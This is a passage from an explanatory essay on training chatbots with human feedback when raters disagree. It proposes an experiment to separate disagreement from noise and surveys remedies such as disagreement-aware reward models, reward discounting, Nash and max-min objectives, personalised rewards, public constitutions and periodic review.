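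There is also less evidence that the gap is growing than that it exists. Two papers at one point in time can't show a trend, and the evaluation organisation METR titled its own November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). But that update included some open-ended tasks on which the models remained weak. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

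All of this concerns how well models perform, not whether a reward stands for the right thing. A model may do badly at research because developers have given it little training on research. Tasks with a disputed goal but an easy measure are more informative. For example, El and Zou's training on simulated customers' choices made a model's sales pitches more appealing to real people. This suggests that training can improve performance on a disputed goal when the results are easy to count. Disagreement matters for whether people welcome the improvement.

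### An experiment that could separate the causes

Researchers could vary disagreement directly by training chatbots on labels from different groups of people. They would first ask a few thousand people to compare pairs of answers on a divisive subject, such as which risky requests a chatbot should refuse. A few weeks later, they would ask the same people again to measure how consistent each person is. Haste and misreading can look like real disagreement, as they did among the experts in *TASTE*, so people should also have time to discuss the answers before the researchers group them by opinion.

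Suppose this produces two camps. The researchers form three pools of 200 raters: one from each camp and a mixed pool with 100 people from each. They match the pools on consistency, so the mixed pool has more disagreement but no more noise. Each pool labels the same pairs of answers the same number of times. The researchers then train a copy of the same model on each pool's labels, for the same number of steps, and have new people from both camps rate the results from 0 to 10.

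A lower score for the mixed pool's model would not be enough to blame the reward, because no single model can fully please two camps that want different things. The researchers also need to know the best scores that were possible. They could estimate these by having both camps rate a large sample of answers to every prompt. The results might look like this:

| | First camp's rating | Second camp's rating | Average |
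|---|---|---|---|
| **Best separate answers for each camp** | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| **Separate models, each trained by one camp** | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| **Best answers that both camps must share** | 6.5 | 5 | 5.75 |
| **Shared model, trained by the mixed pool** | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |

Having to share answers lowers the score by 2.75 points (8.5 − 5.75) under any training method. The shared model loses another 1.25 points because training did not find the best compromise. The separate models lose 0.5 points to ordinary training faults, which leaves 0.75 points (1.25 − 0.5) that the researchers could attribute to disagreement. In this example, the reward also fails by everyone's standard, because the best shared answers would have satisfied both camps more.

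If the shared and separate models lost about the same amount, disagreement would not have made the reward worse in this setting. If the shared model lost more, further versions of the experiment could show why. The theory of RLHF predicts a larger loss when a majority with weak preferences disagrees with a minority with strong ones, so the researchers could compare that case with one where both groups care equally. They could also save each model at several stages of training to see whether the extra loss grows as training continues, or delay the ratings until people have acted on the advice.

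The experiment doesn't need to be very large. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, about 1,100 independent ratings of each model would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points between two models. The researchers would also need several training runs for each pool, because two runs on the same labels can give different results.

To test lock-in, researchers could then give each model new labels from people with different preferences and count how many labels it takes to change its behaviour. This would measure how hard the model is to retrain, but not whether a company would want to retrain it.

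The experiment covers disagreement among raters, so researchers could learn little from it about a seller whose interests conflict with the public's. It would also miss any harm from the choice of proxy, because the researchers choose the same kind of reward for every pool. To measure that harm, they could give united and divided committees the same list of possible rewards, let each committee pick one, and train a model on each choice.

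## What can a developer do when the goal is disputed?

Training a separate chatbot on labels from each side of a dispute would show how much harm the dispute does, but few developers will pay for that experiment each time a reward goes wrong. Cheaper checks can indicate whether people dispute the goal, the reward measures it badly, or both. The results determine which remedies are worth trying.

### Diagnosing the trouble

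The first check is to have raters judge some items twice, a few weeks apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated judgements in two existing datasets. In one, a rater scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers found 44 cases where someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no real preference, and 14 as preferences constructed on the spot. These proportions apply only to the inconsistent cases, not to the whole dataset.

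In the other dataset, people rated the harmfulness of requests from 0 to 100. When two requests meant the same thing but used different words, 16.7 per cent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

A developer might drop the inconsistent raters, but this can mean favouring one side of the dispute. The less consistent half of the raters judged requests about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. A chatbot trained on the remaining labels would probably refuse more requests. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings may come from the scale itself, since someone who rates everything near 100 has little room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering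 produces better reward models.

This check costs little. With 200 independent repeats, a developer could estimate a repeat rate near 90 per cent to within about 4 points.

If raters are each consistent but disagree with one another, the developer can show them each other's reasons. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, put crowdworkers into groups of three with one dissenter each. After two rounds of discussion, each worker chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable", an option that reduces the pressure to fake a consensus. Each worker also named a source of the disagreement, such as missing context or personal taste. Whether a group resolved a case depended partly on why its members had disagreed and how strongly.

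Some raters are unsure what they are judging. *Judgment Sieve* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) measured this ambiguity separately from disagreement between people who were each sure of their answer. When people rated online comments for toxicity, adding context reduced ambiguity by 25.7 per cent for the most ambiguous tenth of comments. But adding context to every comment raised disagreement by 3.5 per cent, so it helps to find out which comments need it.

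The third check is to ask raters which answers they would accept, as well as which one they prefer. Suppose 100 people split 55–45 between two answers. If 90 of them would accept either, the developer can reward either. If each answer is acceptable only to its own supporters, the dispute is real, and the developer should look for a third answer that most people would accept, even if few rank it first. Three raters per prompt, as in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues, are too few for this check.

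Differences between labels can also be harmless. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages describe what Reddit comments implied. Many apparent disagreements came from different but defensible readings of the same comment.

Finally, the developer should show raters the outputs that the reward scores highest, because the other checks examine the raters and not the reward.

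| Check | Result | Likely trouble |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate items twice** | Raters contradict themselves | Noise, unclear instructions or no real preference |
| **Show raters each other's reasons** | They converge | Misreading or missing context |
| **Show raters each other's reasons** | They understand each other and still differ | A disputed goal |
| **Ask what is acceptable** | Most accept both answers | A forced choice that exaggerated the dispute |
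| **Inspect high-scoring outputs** | Every camp dislikes them | A poor measure |
| **Inspect high-scoring outputs** | One camp dislikes them | A reward that favours the other camp |

The last two results can occur together, as they did with the medical answers that were both less accurate and longer. In that case it makes sense to repair the measure first, since everyone benefits.

These checks can still miss a dispute. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and another always takes it to mean "comforting", each will be self-consistent. Raters also cannot speak for people nobody asked, such as the public in El and Zou's experiment with sales pitches.

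### Rewards that record disagreement

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models to predict the spread of raters' opinions instead of a single score, either as an average and a variance or as the share of raters who would give each score from 1 to 5. Given one pair of answers that strongly divided raters and another on which they agreed, the best new model identified the divisive pair 62 per cent of the time on MultiPref, compared with 46 per cent for an ordinary reward model, and 65 per cent on HelpSteer2, compared with 49. It predicted people's preferences about as well as the ordinary model did.

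A detector this weak would raise many false alarms. If its scores for strongly divided pairs and for the rest follow bell curves of equal width, catching a third of MultiPref's strongly divided pairs would mean also flagging a fifth of the others. Only about 11 per cent of the pairs are strongly divided, so five flags in six would be wrong. The model could help a developer choose which pairs to send to more raters, but it couldn't settle which answers are disputed. Zhang and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these rewards.

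Such models need each rater's own labels. According to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), HelpSteer2 originally came with only average scores, and its creators released the individual scores later. The paper also recommends absolute ratings, because a choice between two answers leaves out much of what raters think.

Comparisons have a more basic limitation, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove. Suppose opinions of each answer follow a bell curve with average r and standard deviation s. Then

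P(A beats B) = Φ([r(A) − r(B)] / √[s(A)² + s(B)²])

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Doubling every r and every s leaves this probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can reveal the true size of the spread. Two questions about quality can. If the shares of people who rate an answer above two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, are Φ(z₁) and Φ(z₂), then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s × z₁

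Suppose people judge whether answers fall above 4 and above 7 on an open-ended quality scale. If 84 per cent put an answer above 4 and 50 per cent put it above 7, its average is 7 and its standard deviation is 3. If 98 per cent put another answer above 4 and the same 50 per cent put it above 7, its average is also 7, but its standard deviation is about 1.5. A developer who asks "is this acceptable?" and "is this good?" during the diagnosis already has the data for this calculation.

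Fang and colleagues took their threshold labels from other models instead of people. These labels raised the accuracy of a small reward model trained on MultiPref from 72 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent on one benchmark, but results on a second benchmark were mixed. The spread such a model learns may reflect its own uncertainty more than human disagreement.

### Discounting answers that divide people

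Once a model predicts a spread, training can reduce the reward where the spread is wide. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, scores an action as

score = μ / [1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)]

Here μ is the action's estimated value, σₘ is the disagreement among several copies of the model, and σₕ is the disagreement among raters. The other symbols set the strength of the discount. Suppose λ is 5, α and β are both 0.5, and the copies agree perfectly. An action worth 8 with a rater disagreement of 2 scores 1.3, while an action worth 5 with a rater disagreement of 0.2 scores 3.3, so the program chooses the second.

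In a simulated grid with traps that gave a misleading reward, the discount cut visits to the traps by 93.6 per cent. Measuring the disagreement without acting on it hardly helped. In a smaller grid, an ordinary program fell into the trap 16.2 times on average, and one that only measured both kinds of disagreement fell in 13.5 times. Discounting for the raters' disagreement alone reduced this to 9, for the copies' disagreement alone to 4, and for both to about 0. The program's true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative.

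These tests favoured the method because Singha used three simulated raters and programmed them to disagree about the traps. The method assumes that a reward is more likely to be wrong where raters disagree. That is plausible when the disagreement comes from rater error, but it can be false when raters disagree about values.

Penalising answers that raters disagree about can backfire, as Siththaranjan and colleagues' example of a college-advice chatbot shows. Suppose students rate answers from 0 to 1, and 20 per cent of them give an answer that mentions the Pell Grant a 1, while the rest give it 0.45. Without the grant, the 20 per cent rate the answer 0.3 and the others 0.5. Mentioning the grant has the higher average, 0.56 against 0.46, but also the higher standard deviation, 0.22 against 0.08. A developer who subtracts one standard deviation from each average gets 0.34 with the grant and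 0.38 without it. The chatbot would then leave out the grant because a minority values the information so highly. Fang and colleagues found that a similar rule improved answers, but they measured the improvement with another reward model.

### One model for people who disagree

Nash learning has the best possible worst-case guarantee, and Halpern and colleagues point out that its mix of answers can also reflect an unresolved dispute. If a third of users rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. Nash learning then gives each answer a third of the time.

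Despite its good worst-case guarantee, unrestricted Nash learning can give an answer with a lower average rating than RLHF does. If one answer beats every other, even narrowly, Nash learning always gives that answer. In the earlier example with a lukewarm majority and three possible answers, RLHF settled on B, which had an average rating of 0.67. Nash learning would settle on A, which has an average rating of 0.33 but wins 53 per cent of its comparisons with B.

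A max-min objective instead maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off group. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chua and colleagues list among methods for diverse preferences, is one example. In the lukewarm-majority case, answer A gives the majority a satisfaction of 0.55 and the minority 0, while B gives them 0.45 and 1. If the developer must choose one answer under this objective, it is B. If the model may alternate, it should give each answer half the time, so that both groups average 0.5. Compared with always giving B, this raises the majority's satisfaction by 0.05 and lowers the minority's by 0.5.

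The result also depends on who defines the groups. If the developer divides users by region and every region has the same mix of opinions, every group has the same average satisfaction. Max-min then maximises the overall average and selects B every time.

### A separate reward for each user

Personalisation lets a system give different users different answers. A full reward model for each user would need too much data, so developers usually learn a few common components, such as detail and caution, and use a handful of each user's choices to estimate how much weight that user gives each component. A coarser approach, which Halpern and colleagues also describe, is to train a small set of reward models that together reproduce the observed split in preferences. If 60 per cent of people prefer one answer to another, three out of five models might score it higher. The system can show users several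 answers, or pick the model that best matches what a user says they want.

Personalising the reward works well for length and format, which caused many of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined, because giving one user short answers doesn't harm another who gets long ones. Disputes over risky requests are different because the people a dangerous answer would harm are often not the ones asking for it. A personalised reward settles these disputes in favour of the person asking, without input from the people at risk.

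It can also hold users to their old views, as the assistant does in Tomašev and colleagues' model. If that assistant never updates its picture of the user, the equations imply that the user's values move at only

w / (w + α)

of society's speed, where w is the pull of the user's own experience and α is the pull of the assistant. With w at 0.05 and α at 0.1, the user moves a third as fast and falls further behind for as long as they rely on the assistant. Some users may want that stability. But a developer who means to serve people's present values has to keep asking what those are, and should show users what the system has inferred so that they can correct it.

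### Principles chosen in public

A developer can also let people argue about the principles before training begins. In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers against written principles, and its judgements provide the reward. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), which Halpern and colleagues cite, used public input to choose the principles. People who cannot agree on thousands of individual answers may still agree on a page of rules, which anyone can read.

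Agreement on a written draft may hide the dispute, though. Nearly everyone could support "be helpful and avoid harm" without agreeing on whether a chatbot should explain how to physically discipline a pet. Halpern and colleagues note that somebody still has to use discretion when principles conflict. As a safeguard, participants can apply the draft to hard cases before they adopt it. If two camps approve the same sentence but apply it in opposite ways, they have not yet settled the dispute.

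Chen and Zhang tested a small version of this process, in which groups discussed disputed items and wrote guidelines for later raters. On the most disputed tenth of items, the guidelines cut disagreement by 22.2 per cent when people rated how similar two words were, but by only 11.2 per cent when they rated toxicity. Deliberation may therefore help less where values matter more, although two tasks are too few to be sure. Lower disagreement can mean that later raters are following a rule they would not have chosen.

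### Training less and reviewing sooner

Weaker optimisation limits the damage from any mistake in the reward. In the lukewarm-majority example with only two answers, A had 53 per cent of the wins, but strong optimisation (κ = 40) made the model give A 99 per cent of the time. With κ at 10 the model would give A 76 per cent of the time, and with κ at 1, 53 per cent, the same as A's share of wins. But weaker optimisation also leaves more of the errors that everyone wants removed, so the developer would ideally use it only on disputed questions, which existing detectors are poor at finding.

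Leaving the disputed part out of training doesn't make a model neutral, because the model will still give whatever answers its earlier training made likely. The developer could instead train it to set out several views or to ask what the user means. Common evaluations may penalise asking. Zhang and colleagues found that a language-model judge scored answers covering several interpretations of an unclear prompt 8.5 out of 10 on average, and requests for clarification 6.9.

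A fixed review date helps both when a reward was wrong from the start and when people have since changed their minds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that raters' labels drift over time and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. The developer could have raters judge the same 200 items at every review. If agreement with the old labels fell from 90 to 80 per cent, the drop would probably not be due to chance. The developer could then ask the raters for their reasons, which might show whether their values had changed or only their reading of the instructions.

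The return of American school tests after the 2020 pause suggests that setting a review date achieves little by itself. A developer should therefore collect at least one rival measure from the start, and make the old reward expire unless someone renews it. Each review costs money, though, and gives every side another chance to lobby.

### When better specification makes lock-in worse

The entries below are judgements based on how each remedy works, not measured effects.

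| Remedy | Effect on bad specification | Effect on lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting a spread** | Helps to find disputed answers | Helps, by keeping a record of dissent |
| **Discounting** | Helps if disagreement marks errors | Little |
| **Nash learning** | Limits the worst-case loss | Can worsen it when a narrow winner takes everything |
| **Max-min objective** | Protects the worst-off group | Can worsen it if the groups never change |
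| **Personalised rewards** | Helps where users don't affect others | Can worsen it by fixing each user's past preferences |
| **Public principles** | Helps if people agree on how to apply them | Mixed, since public approval makes revision harder to justify |
| **Weaker optimisation** | Limits the harm from a bad reward | Helps, by keeping rival answers in use |
| **Review dates** | Helps only after some harm | Helps if an alternative is ready |

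Developers often collect new comparisons from a model's own outputs, so it matters whether the model still gives rival answers. If it gives A 53 per cent of the time and B otherwise, about half of all randomly drawn pairs compare the two. If it gives A 99 per cent of the time, only about 2 per cent do, so strong training leaves little evidence for revising the reward. The developer could add old answers to the comparisons, but this creates a mismatch between the data and the model. Oko and colleagues found that such a mismatch can worsen RLHF's worst case. A moderate mismatch may still be acceptable if it lets the developer revise the reward.

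### Who chooses the rule?

Every remedy here relies on a rule that people can dispute. In the lukewarm-majority example, majority rule selects A, the highest average selects B, and max-min alternates between them. Letting people vote on the rule only raises the question of who may vote and how to count the votes. Halpern and colleagues make a similar point about constitutions, which also come from combining people's preferences.

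A developer can't avoid having a rule for combining conflicting preferences. Ordinary RLHF uses one, the Borda count, even if the developer doesn't know it. Making the rule explicit lets people see who loses under it and argue for another. People who disagree about particular answers may also accept the same rule, because it will apply to many disputes and they expect to win some of them. Sometimes the choice of rule makes no difference, since any sensible rule will reject an answer that every group likes less than an available alternative.

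This reply is weaker for a group that expects to lose every time, and it fails when the dispute is about who should have a say. For example, taxpayers, kitchen staff and parents can't adopt a fair procedure for choosing a canteen menu until someone has decided which of them may take part.
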